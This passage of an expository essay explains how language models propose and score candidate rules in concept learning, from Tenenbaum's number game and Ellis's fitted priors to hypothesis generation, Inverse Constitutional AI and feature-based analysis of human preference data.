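The prior doesn't need to be very precise to do this. For number concepts, Piriyakulkij and colleagues favour short descriptions by dividing a rule's plausibility by *e*, about 2.7, for every word. "Powers of two except 32" is two words longer than "powers of two", so its plausibility is 7.4 times lower, which outweighs its advantage of 1.85. A gentler prior, inversely proportional to the number of words, would penalise it by only 5/3, or 1.67, and the longer rule would narrowly win.

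The penalty for an exception stays the same, while the evidence for it grows with each example that isn't 32. Under the stricter prior, "powers of two except 32" would become as probable as "powers of two" after 13 examples without a 32. This is reasonable if the examples are random, since the chance of missing 32 in 13 draws from the powers of two is only about 13%.

The noise term *ε* guards against the opposite mistake, discarding a good rule because of one bad example. Suppose the person adds 24 to the list. "Powers of two" would be ruled out if *ε* were 0, but at 0.05 it still beats "even numbers" by about 60 to 1, because a single slip is more likely than four powers of two in a row from someone who meant even numbers. Ellis estimated *ε* from people's answers rather than choosing it by hand.

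### When the examples are not random

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept, but a teacher picks them on purpose. A teacher might leave out 32 because four powers of two seemed enough, in which case its absence is not evidence about the concept. Ellis notes that a teacher and a learner have to reason about each other's beliefs, which the model leaves out.

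The assumption fails more obviously if the learner picks the numbers itself. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash propose rules for numbers from 0 to 100 and let the learner check whether particular numbers belonged. In one run the concept was "multiples of 4", and this rule at first had 83% of the weight. The learner then checked 64 and 32, both of which belonged, and soon gave "powers of two" a weight that rounded to 1.00. It returned to the right rule only when it checked 36.

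The likelihood formula probably caused much of this error. Both rules include 64 and 32, so the learner could not use those answers to decide which rule was right. But the formula treats each "yes" as a random draw from the concept. Since the range contains 26 multiples of 4 and only 7 powers of two, each such answer multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by about 3.7. A posterior of 1.00 therefore means only that a rule scored far higher than the others on the list, under the score's assumptions.

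The size principle doesn't apply to many tasks. If each example pairs an input with the output of a deterministic program, a candidate program has a likelihood of 1 if it reproduces every output and 0 if it doesn't. All the programs that fit therefore have the same likelihood, and only the prior distinguishes them. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) study a learner that requests the outputs of chosen inputs until one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the weight. They prove that it selects the wrong group exactly when that group fits every requested output and had more prior weight than the right one. In their experiments, the prior came from a language model, and its poor calibration limited the method's accuracy.

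### From all possible rules to a short list

Ellis's model can't add up the weights of infinitely many sentences, so it scores only the sentences a language model proposes. In the number game, the prompt for Codex listed four sample concepts, such as "the number is a power of 3", then gave the examples and ended with "The number is" for Codex to complete.

Ellis then had to stop the proposer's habits from distorting the weights. If Codex writes "even numbers" in 40 of 100 attempts, this may show only that the phrase is common. The standard correction, called *importance sampling*, gives each proposal *C* the weight

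*p*(*C*) × *p*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>K</sub>* | *C*) / *q*(*C* | *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>K</sub>*)

where *q* is the probability that the proposer writes *C* after seeing the examples. A rule that the proposer writes twice as often gets half the weight each time. GPT-4, which Ellis used for other tasks, did not reveal these probabilities. Ellis therefore simply removed duplicates and gave each remaining rule the weight *p*(*C*) × *p*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>K</sub>* | *C*). In the number game, where both methods were possible, removing duplicates matched people's judgements at least as well.

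Neither method helps if "powers of two" is missing from the list, because the weights of the listed rules add up to 1 whether or not the list is any good.

Removing duplicates also leaves paraphrases. "Even numbers" and "multiples of two" are different strings, so they count as two rules, and an idea with many wordings can collect more weight than it should. Chan and Cotterell avoid this by running the programs on a fixed random sample of inputs and pooling the weight of programs whose outputs all agree. Programs that agree on the sample may still differ elsewhere, but probably not by much. If a program has prior *p* and matches the true one on *N* random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* it errs on no more than a share

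(ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*

of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. For a program with a prior of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.7%. For a program with a prior of one in a trillion, it is 3.1%.

To calculate the likelihood, the learner needs to know which numbers an English rule includes. Ellis had Codex complete a Python function from the comment "Write a python function to check if a number is" followed by the rule. Codex always produced its most probable continuation, so the same rule always gave the same program. The system then ran the program on every number from 1 to 100 and counted the numbers it accepted.

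Translation was easier than proposing. When Ellis replaced Codex with Meta's Llama 2, an open and presumably weaker model, the results were just as good if Llama 2 only translated. When Llama 2 proposed the rules, the results were worse with few samples but nearly as good with more, which suggests that scoring can make up for a mediocre proposer if the list of candidates is long enough.

### A prior learned from human judgements

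Ellis tried two priors. The simpler one takes a small language model, CodeGen, and uses the probability that it gives to the text of the rule. The other is fitted to people's judgements. A sentence encoder (a network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers) turns each rule into 384 features *φ*(*C*), and the prior is

*p<sub>θ</sub>*(*C*) ∝ exp(*θ* · *φ*(*C*))

where *θ* is a list of 384 adjustable weights, one for each feature.

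The fitting doesn't require anybody to write down a rule. Each item of data consists of some examples, a test number and the average human judgement *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, of whether the number belongs. If *p* is the model's own probability that the number belongs, the fitting chooses *θ* to maximise the sum of

*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

over all the data. Suppose that people accept 32 more readily than the model predicts. The fitting then raises the prior of rules that include 32 and lowers that of rules that exclude it. Since the prior works on features of the sentence, similar rules that the model hasn't seen before rise or fall too.

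Ellis compared the predictions with the ratings that Tenenbaum had collected. With 50 to 100 proposals, they matched closely only with the fitted prior, while the CodeGen prior gave only a decent fit. The fit was significantly worse when the rules were Python programs instead of English sentences, even with a fitted prior for code. It was also poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible number concepts to guess blindly. Even with about 10,000 hypotheses, DreamCoder, a program-learning system with a hand-made language for number concepts, matched people less well. Ellis suggests that since 50 to 100 proposals are enough to match the average of eight people, each person might need only a couple of dozen.

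This evidence comes from only eight sets of examples, each with ratings for about 30 test numbers, while the model has around 400 adjustable parameters. Ellis always tested the model on ratings it had not been fitted to, which rules out simple memorisation. But Ellis held back individual ratings, so the model could apparently still be fitted to ratings of other numbers for the same examples. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that the prior would work for quite different number concepts.

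Asking a language model directly whether a number belongs to a concept does not replace a fitted prior, at least with older models. Ellis found that GPT-4's answers differed markedly from people's. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. After a single example, people accepted both nearby numbers and numbers related by a rule, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen.

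Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of Tenenbaum's model to see which version best matched each of them. They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Mismatch with people | Mismatch with o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Consistency check in place of the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Single most probable rule, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Best-fitting rule, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

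People looked most like learners who use a prior and average over several rules. o1-mini looked most like a learner that ignores the prior and picks the best-fitting rule, and so prefers "2, 8, 16 or 64" to "powers of two". The other models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried, including GPT-4o, generalised even less systematically. These models are all old now, and current ones may well do better.

The size principle didn't improve the match with people here, although it had clearly helped in Tenenbaum's experiment. This may be because Bazigaran and Sohn's data include many single numbers, for which the principle matters little, and rules such as 2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 that the model's list doesn't contain.

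### Learning logical concepts

The number game has no right answers, so Ellis also used a larger experiment in which people learned the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". Each round showed one to five shapes that varied in size, colour and form. Participants picked the shapes they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answer. The data cover 112 concepts and 1,596 participants, about 20 for each version of a concept. Some concepts depend only on the shape itself, such as "green triangles", while others depend on the rest of the group, such as "the largest".

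The likelihood changes because the learner now sees negative as well as positive examples. Ellis assumes a person follows the rule *C* with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise guesses "yes" at some base rate *α*. The probability of a "yes" is then (1 − *ε*) + *εα* for a shape the rule includes and *εα* for one it excludes. Older examples also count for less, because people forget. If the learner has seen *K* examples, the log-likelihood of example *k* is multiplied by (1 + *K* − *k*)<sup>−*β*</sup>. If *β* is 1, the latest example counts in full, the one before it counts half and the one before that a third.

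GPT-4 proposed 100 rules after every round, in ten lists of ten, because asking for lists produced more variety than asking for one rule at a time. With the fitted prior, the model reached an R² of 0.81 and came within 3% of human accuracy. GPT-4 on its own did much worse on both measures. Another model searched a purpose-built logical language with roughly a billion proposals and matched people slightly less well.

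The fitted prior was critical in this experiment. A logical concept can be worded in many ways, and the CodeGen prior was very sensitive to the choice of wording. "Small green triangles" and "a triangle, provided that it is small and green" describe the same shapes, but a prior based on the probability of the text can give them very different weights. The fitted prior could learn to depend on the meaning instead.

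Ellis fitted the prior to one group of participants and tested it on another, who had learned the same 112 concepts from different examples. The figure of 0.81 therefore shows that the prior carries over to new people and examples, but is little evidence that it carries over to new concepts. A follow-up with 16 participants partly addressed this. Without refitting, the model correctly predicted that people would quickly learn two concepts from outside the original set, one of them "shapes with the majority colour".

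### Revising the rules as examples arrive

Ellis's model has no memory of its earlier conclusions in the number game, where it scores all the examples at once. In the wudsy task it writes a fresh list after each round and keeps adding to the old one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead keep a small pool of rules, each in both English and Python, and revise it with every example, using a method called *sequential Monte Carlo*. When a new example arrives, the system takes three steps:

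1. The language model reads the current pool and all the examples so far, and writes revised rules.
2. The system reweights the old and new rules by their prior and by how well their programs fit all the examples.
3. It draws a new pool at random in proportion to the weights, so that strong rules appear several times and weak ones tend to disappear.

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), which introduced the method, the language model rewrote only the worst-fitting rules. This saves effort and avoids damaging rules that already work.

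The 2026 version used list functions from *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024). These tasks vary a good deal in difficulty. In an easy one, [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone sees within three examples that each number appears twice. In a hard one, [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half of the participants never found the rule, which is to take the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements.

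The model reproduced people's average accuracy and how it rose from one example to the next. On 70 of 100 tasks, its learning curve was closer to people's than those of two alternatives. One was the specialised search that Rule and colleagues had designed. The other used the same language model but processed all the examples together, and was the best match on only about 15 tasks. Revising rules as the examples arrive therefore seems to matter, although the comparison doesn't show that people revise them in the same way.

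Changing the order of the examples provides a more specific test. In an earlier experiment, people saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 one at a time. They settled on something like "numbers around 30" and stuck with it, even though the later numbers suggested multiples of three. Other people saw the same numbers with the 31 near the end: 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39. They settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

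The formula for the posterior gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, because it multiplies the same likelihoods. This difference can instead come from keeping only a small pool of rules. After 30, 31 and 33, few rules about multiples of three remain in the pool, and the language model mostly revises the rules about nearby numbers that are still there. The sequential model showed the same order effects as people. When participants also had to memorise three unrelated numbers, they held on to their first idea more firmly, and cutting the model's pool from 70 rules to 20 reproduced this effect.

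A model of human thinking should reproduce these effects, but they are a defect in a tool for finding out what someone meant, because a person who lists seven examples in no particular order means the same concept whichever comes first. A system that revises a small pool of candidate rules could get stuck on its first guess. Running it again with the examples shuffled would be an easy way to check.

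### Matching people and finding the rule

The method that best matches human behaviour is often not the best at finding the right rule. The clearest example comes from Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* compared two versions of the sequential model on games that people had also played. One version treated rules as strict, while the other treated them as fuzzy, so that a scene could break the rule and still sometimes get a "yes". At the end, each player judged eight new scenes.

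| Player | Correct out of 8 | R² with people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | not applicable |
| Model with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |
| Model with strict rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |

The strict version played the game much better but was a much less accurate imitation of the players. Extra computation, beyond a certain point, also made the model less like people. Ellis likewise found that tuning the prior for accuracy could raise the model slightly above human performance on the wudsy task, but its answers then matched people's less closely.

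A model of people should reproduce their mistakes. In one wudsy task, the correct rule was "the largest shape, if it is also blue", but both the participants and Ellis's model seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead. If the largest shape is green, the correct rule selects nothing, while the mistaken rule still selects the largest of any blue shapes. Making the same error as people counts in the model's favor, but it would be a failure in a system meant to find the correct rule.

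These experiments also measure how people interpret someone else's examples. The raters in the number game guessed at a concept, and the researchers wrote the list functions themselves. A prior fitted to such data describes what a typical reader would think the examples mean. This is still a sensible starting point, because people who give examples usually expect others to interpret them as most people would. It will be least reliable when the person giving the examples, such as a specialist, has an unusual concept in mind.

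Averaging the ratings also loses information about individual raters. After seeing only 16, the raters on average gave 64 about a 50% chance of belonging. Each rater may have been unsure, or half may have been confident that it belonged and half that it didn't. A model can match the average perfectly in either case. According to Ellis, modelling a whole population may also take more proposals than modelling one person, because different people have different rules in mind.

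Suppose 70% of people who give a certain set of examples mean one rule and 30% mean another. A perfect model of the population gives the rules weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the system always acts on the rule with the higher weight, it misunderstands three people in ten, and collecting more ratings from the public won't reduce that number. Another example from the person concerned would help, as would their answer to a question about a case where the two rules give different results.

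## Candidate rules for text, images and preferences that no program can check

A program could apply nearly all the rules discussed so far, but nobody can write a reliable one for "is sarcastic" or "is the more cautious answer". A person or a language model has to read each example and judge whether the rule holds. The labels are also less reliable, because people disagree about sarcasm and choose inconsistently between answers. Even a good rule has exceptions. Someone who generally prefers cautious answers, for example, will sometimes pick a bold one because it is funnier.

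A checker for such rules can't require a perfect fit. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that the judge independently misapplies the right rule to 10% of the examples. The right rule then appears to fit any one example 82% of the time, but it appears to fit 20 out of 20 examples only about 2% of the time. A checker that discarded every rule with a counterexample would almost always discard the right one. Researchers therefore score rules by how well they predict the labels overall, which requires far more examples than the three or four in an ARC puzzle.

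### Describing how two sets of texts differ

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that reads two sets of texts and writes a description that is true more often of one set than of the other, such as "is military-related". GPT-3 proposed the descriptions, but its prompt could fit only five texts from each set, and five random texts could easily mislead it if the sets overlapped. So the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the sets apart and chose many of the texts from those it classified most confidently. They ran 30 prompts with different texts and took two answers from each, which gave 60 candidate descriptions.

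A second model, the verifier, then read one text from each set and answered a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answered again with the texts swapped, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would give a description no credit. The score was the average over 400 random pairs. A score of 0.5 means no difference between the sets, and 1 means the description separates them perfectly.

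The researchers tried this on 54 classification datasets whose categories people had already described. They counted a success if any of the system's top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one.

| System | Successes out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 |
| Smaller GPT-3 with verifier | 17 |
| The same, after training the proposer on 302 descriptions | 33 |
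| Larger GPT-3, trained, with verifier | 41 |

Some of the failures were descriptions that correlated with the correct one but had a different meaning, such as "people need shelter" for "there is an earthquake". In one case the system's description was better than the accepted one. Several papers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models recognise subjective writing, but the system described the difference as film reviews versus plot summaries, which is how the dataset was built.

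A statistical score doesn't show which of two real differences the user cares about. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They tested this on 300 artificial problems in which two sets of texts differed in two ways. For example, one set might be in English and mostly about sports, and the other in French and mostly about art, with the goal of comparing topics. GPT-4 with a verifier gave the intended answer 27% of the time with the goal and 15% without it. With the goal but no verifier, it did so 8% of the time.

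The 2023 system scores a description *h* by its *validity*,

*V*(*h*) = average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over set A − average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over set B

where *T*(*h*, *x*) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of the text *x*. If 30% of the reviews in A clearly mention legroom and 14% of those in B do, the validity is 0.16. The system splits each set in half. GPT-3 writes 60 candidates from samples of one half, and a model trained to imitate crowdworkers estimates their validity on that half. A *t*-test then discards any candidate whose *p*-value, the chance of seeing so large a difference if there were none, exceeds 0.001. The other half is for people to check the results.

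On 675 real problems, this left 3,296 descriptions. Crowdworkers are expensive, so the researchers picked 21 and had workers judge each on fewer than 200 held-back texts. Thirteen were still significant after a correction for multiple testing that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Since the researchers chose the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, their success rate is weak evidence about the other 3,275.

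### What a judge's errors do to the score

Luck is probably a small problem. If the system tested 60 candidates in each direction on all 675 problems, about 81 worthless candidates would pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance, out of the 3,296 that passed. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry, because the test only shows that the judge answered "yes" more often for one set.

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of sarcastic texts (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of the others (its *specificity*). If 100 of 1,000 texts are sarcastic, the judge flags 90 of them and 90 of the other 900. Only half of the 180 texts it flags are sarcastic, although it classifies 90% of all texts correctly.

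The comparison between two sets can survive such errors. If the judge is equally accurate on both, then

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the judge above, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8, and a true difference of zero stays zero. A judge whose accuracy differs between the sets is a bigger problem. Suppose the judge tends to mistake anger for sarcasm, and set B contains more angry texts, so the judge's specificity on B is only 80%. If 10% of each set is sarcastic, the judge flags 18% of A and 27% of B. This difference comes entirely from the judge's errors, and collecting more texts won't remove it but will make it more statistically significant.

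In Zhong's 2023 experiment, the model's estimates were consistently higher than the crowdworkers'. For "mentions lack of legroom", which distinguished reviews of a low-cost airline from those of its parent, the model estimated a validity of 0.38 and the workers 0.16. For a description of how Barack Obama spoke about immigrants, the figures were 0.35 and 0.16, and the model's *p*-value was about 10<sup>−73</sup>. If the model had made errors at the same rate in both sets of texts, its estimates would have been too low, so either its error rates differed between the sets or the workers' inconsistency lowered their estimates. Across all the descriptions the workers checked, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

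People can correct for a judge's errors by labelling a sample from each set by hand. This gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that set, and the true rate is then

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives 10% for both sets. Labelling a sample from only one set would leave the false difference in place.

### A bank of rules that grows from mistakes

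Zhong's systems propose all their candidates before checking any. HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, revises its candidates as it works through a set of labelled examples. It keeps a bank of 3 or 20 hypotheses, such as "tweets that include a link are less likely to be retweeted". For each new example, the language model makes a separate prediction with each of the hypotheses that currently have the highest rewards. The reward of hypothesis *i* is

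*r<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* + *α* √(ln *t* / *n<sub>i</sub>*)

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is its accuracy on the *n<sub>i</sub>* examples it has faced, *t* is the number of examples so far and *α* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses that have had few trials. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the system has reached example 100. A hypothesis with 70% accuracy over 90 trials gets a reward of 0.81, while one with 60% over only 10 trials gets 0.94, so the newer one gets another chance.

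An example goes into a pool if enough of the hypotheses get it wrong. When the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to explain the examples in it, and the old and new hypotheses with the highest rewards stay in the bank. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 patch its first idea with exceptions. This method avoids that, because a new hypothesis can cover the hard cases without changing the old one. But the pool will also collect mislabeled examples, and a hypothesis that explains those is useless.

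The tests used three models of the time and 200 training examples per task. In an artificial task, customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts, and HypoGeniC found the rule. On fake hotel reviews, which people detect at about chance level, it beat prompting with three examples by 13.9% on average. The gain was 3.3% on predicting which of two news headlines got more clicks. The 24.9% gain on tweets is inflated, because Claude 2.1's safety behaviour interfered with the three-example prompting. With GPT-3.5-turbo, HypoGeniC did slightly worse on tweets than three-example prompting.

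Zhou and colleagues also report that accuracy reached 84 to 89% on the three real tasks if one picked the best hypothesis for each example after seeing the answer. This is weak support for their claim that the hypotheses are good, because these tasks have only two possible answers, and three coin flips would include the right one 87.5% of the time. Better evidence is that hypotheses written by one model remained useful when another model applied them.

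The same procedure works on images if the judge can process them. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, had GPT-4o write rules for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The best single rule from each method correctly classified 75 to 78% of the images, whether or not the method gave GPT-4o any examples.

Real data rarely come with a known answer, so some benchmarks plant one in the data. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of planted hypotheses that a system recovers. The best model found 93.8% in the basic cases but 38.8% in harder ones. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) hides causal mechanisms in tables of data, including effects that reverse in part of the population. It argues that one can't score a system just by matching its proposals to a list of planted answers. A proposal may be true without being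 on the list, or it may name the right variables but get the direction of the effect wrong.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, which proposes hypotheses from raw text and puts them through formal statistical tests. These provide stronger evidence than predictive accuracy, which earlier generators relied on. *HypoEval* (2025) uses the hypothesis bank for a new purpose, guiding a model that grades generated text. It builds the bank partly from human ratings and partly from research literature.

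### Recovering principles from people's choices

Preference data matters most in practice. Companies train chatbots on large collections of choices in which a person saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. The record shows which answer the person picked but usually not why, so developers don't know what rule they are teaching.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the reasons as a short list of written principles. In Constitutional AI, people write such a list (a "constitution") and a model uses it to give feedback. The inverse method, ICAI, starts from the feedback and has five steps:

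1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The system groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The system drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

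A single choice fits a huge number of principles, so the proposals in step 1 are little more than guesses. Removing the last two steps hurt the results more than any other change tested.

The researchers test a constitution by giving it to a judge model, which then predicts unseen choices. But the judge may be able to predict people's preferences without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each rated by four people, GPT-4o predicted the choices about as well without a constitution as with one, so its accuracy there is no evidence that the principles are right.

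The researchers therefore reversed every choice. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices in a separate set of 65 reversed pairs. In a larger test with 324 pairs in each set, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The principles must have carried information, because GPT-4o had to act against its own preferences. With the same principles, GPT-3.5-turbo did no better than guessing.

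ICAI can also point to habits that developers might not want to teach. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and about 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics. People may have chosen longer answers for the extra information rather than for their length, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well.

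### The same principles in different hands

A list of principles needs a way to combine them before it can serve as a rule, because "be brief" may favour one answer and "be thorough" the other. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by comparing a judge that reads the whole list with simple ways of counting the principles' separate votes, across three preference datasets and six models. They also tried ICAI+, an improved version that discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after examining cases where they succeed and fail. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

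| How the principles become a choice | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole list | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1 | 62.5 |

With the original ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice only 73% of the time. Since both worked from the same list, the model must have used something besides the list, such as its own weighting of the principles. Some of its accuracy therefore came from the model itself rather than from the list. The better principles of ICAI+ nearly closed the gap in accuracy and raised agreement to 78%.

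The models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model judging the same cases twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. If its errors were random and independent, roughly one judgement in nine would be wrong, close to the error rate of the 90% judge in the example above. The further drop to 73% between models suggests that they also understand the words differently. ICAI+ barely reduced those differences.

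Principles can also be based on the reasons people state. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles of this kind with ICAI's. When participants rated the principles one at a time, the two sets did not differ significantly on six of seven measures. But ratings of single principles are a poor guide to how people judge a whole list. Factual accuracy mattered considerably when participants chose between constitutions, but it ranked only tenth out of 20 when principles were rated individually.

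### Starting from learned features

ICAI can only find principles that a language model happens to suggest when it reads a pair. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues first use a small network to find recurring differences, then use the language model only to name them. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of such networks, argues that they are better than simpler tools at listing unknown concepts, though simpler tools work well for concepts that researchers already have in mind.

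The method turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns 32 features from these differences. About four of them are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, for example "uses emojis". GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The system keeps the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's strength.

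Finally, the system estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

probability that the first answer wins = *σ*(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)

Here *z* is the strength of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in length and *σ* converts any number into a probability. Including *ℓ* keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is common in long answers.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They scored predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model, which predicts choices without explaining them, averaged 0.766. So about four active features per pair gave around two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The reward model's modest score suggests that the choices are noisy.

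In one dataset, some people had explained their choices, and a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases. Four random inactive features matched in 33.3% of cases, so the matching was fairly loose, but the difference is large.

The method found more than one and a half times as many significant preferences as ICAI. For example, ICAI missed that a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points. The pairs in which this feature was strongest typically contained a proper refusal and an unsafe answer, and people mostly chose the unsafe one. When the researchers reversed the choice in 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing gets 25%. Its other scores hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because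 changing the choices identified by the feature had the expected effect.

Even an accurate description can suggest the wrong rule. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. "Avoid sustainability" and "stay on topic" both fit these choices, but they would favour different answers to a question about green travel.

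Choosing features from the same data used to test them can also exaggerate the results. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids this by using a network already trained on a separate body of text, then running formal tests on the data of interest.

### When the proposer and the judge share a misreading

Many of these systems use one model, or two closely related ones, to write the rules and to check them, which risks inflated scores. In a small experiment in Zhong's 2023 paper, the model Flan-T5 wrote descriptions of groups of four texts and scored them itself, and the researchers then trained it on its highest-scoring descriptions. Its own validity score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the score from crowdworkers rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The training improved the descriptions a little, but much less than the model's own scores suggested.

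Suppose a person gives a model a set of angry reviews, and the model confuses anger with sarcasm. It proposes the rule "is sarcastic" and, when it checks the rule, marks the angry reviews as sarcastic. The rule gets an excellent score on both old and new reviews because the model makes the same mistake on both, and it correctly identifies angry reviews as long as the same model applies it. But if the system shows the person a list of candidate rules, they will reject "is sarcastic", even though it is the one that works. Someone who wanted sarcastic reviews would approve the rule and get a filter for angry ones.

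Learned features don't remove this problem. If a feature responds to anger, GPT-5 might label it sarcasm, and GPT-5-mini might mark the angry answers as sarcastic. The marks would then correlate well with the feature, so the wrong description would pass.

Asking the same model again exposes only its random errors. The disagreements that Clifford and colleagues measured suggest that a different model can reveal some of the misreadings, but models that learned from similar text may well share others. The most direct check is for the person who supplied the examples to label some cases, including ones the judge did not flag, without seeing the model's answers. In the example of 1,000 texts, a person who reads 20 flagged texts will find about ten false alarms. The ten sarcastic texts that the judge missed are scattered among the 820 unflagged texts, so finding one requires reading about 80.

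## Which concepts words and code can state

All of these methods search for a rule in words or code, so they cannot find a concept that can't be expressed in either. English has a clear advantage here over the small formal languages that researchers used to build for each task. Ellis demonstrated this by adding two concepts to the "wudsy" experiment, one in which the wudsy shapes were those with the majority colour and another in which they were those with the least common colour.

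Both concepts are easy to state in English, but the logical language that Ellis used for comparison could not represent either. It had 28 primitives, including the colours, shapes and sizes, "and" and "or", "every" and "some", and comparisons of size. These were chosen for the concepts in the original experiment. Adding a way to count shapes and a way to refer to every colour would have fixed the problem, but nobody had foreseen the need. Andreas and colleagues had pointed out this drawback of hand-built primitives.

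Sixteen people, mostly from Ellis's academic department, each tried to learn one of the two concepts over 15 rounds, which took about five minutes. They learned "majority colour" after two rounds and "least common colour" after three. Ellis's model took two and four rounds, while a search through the logical language would have failed however long it ran. The human figures are rough, since only about eight people tried each concept.

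### Stating a concept and listing its members

Being able to express a concept is of little use by itself. If the number of cases is finite, even a crude language can state every concept by listing its members. DreamCoder's language for the number game had the numbers from 1 to 100, sets with a single member and a way to merge sets. These are enough to build all 2<sup>100</sup> possible concepts (about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>), but DreamCoder matched people's judgements less well than Ellis's model did.

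A useful statement of a concept is short and gives the right answer for new cases. The phrase "prime numbers" is two words long and determines whether any number belongs. DreamCoder's language had primitives for squares, powers, multiples and intervals but none for primes, so it would need something close to a list of the 25 primes up to 100. A learner who had seen 3, 11, 41 and 67 would have no reason to prefer this list to any other list of 25 numbers that includes those four, and the list doesn't determine whether 101 belongs.

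No vocabulary can give every concept a short description. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> five-word strings. Even if every string meant something different, they would describe fewer than one in ten billion of the sets of whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding a word gives a few more sets a short description, but nearly all the others still need one about as long as a list of their members. The choice of vocabulary therefore determines which concepts count as simple.

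### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much depends on this choice. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "Emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

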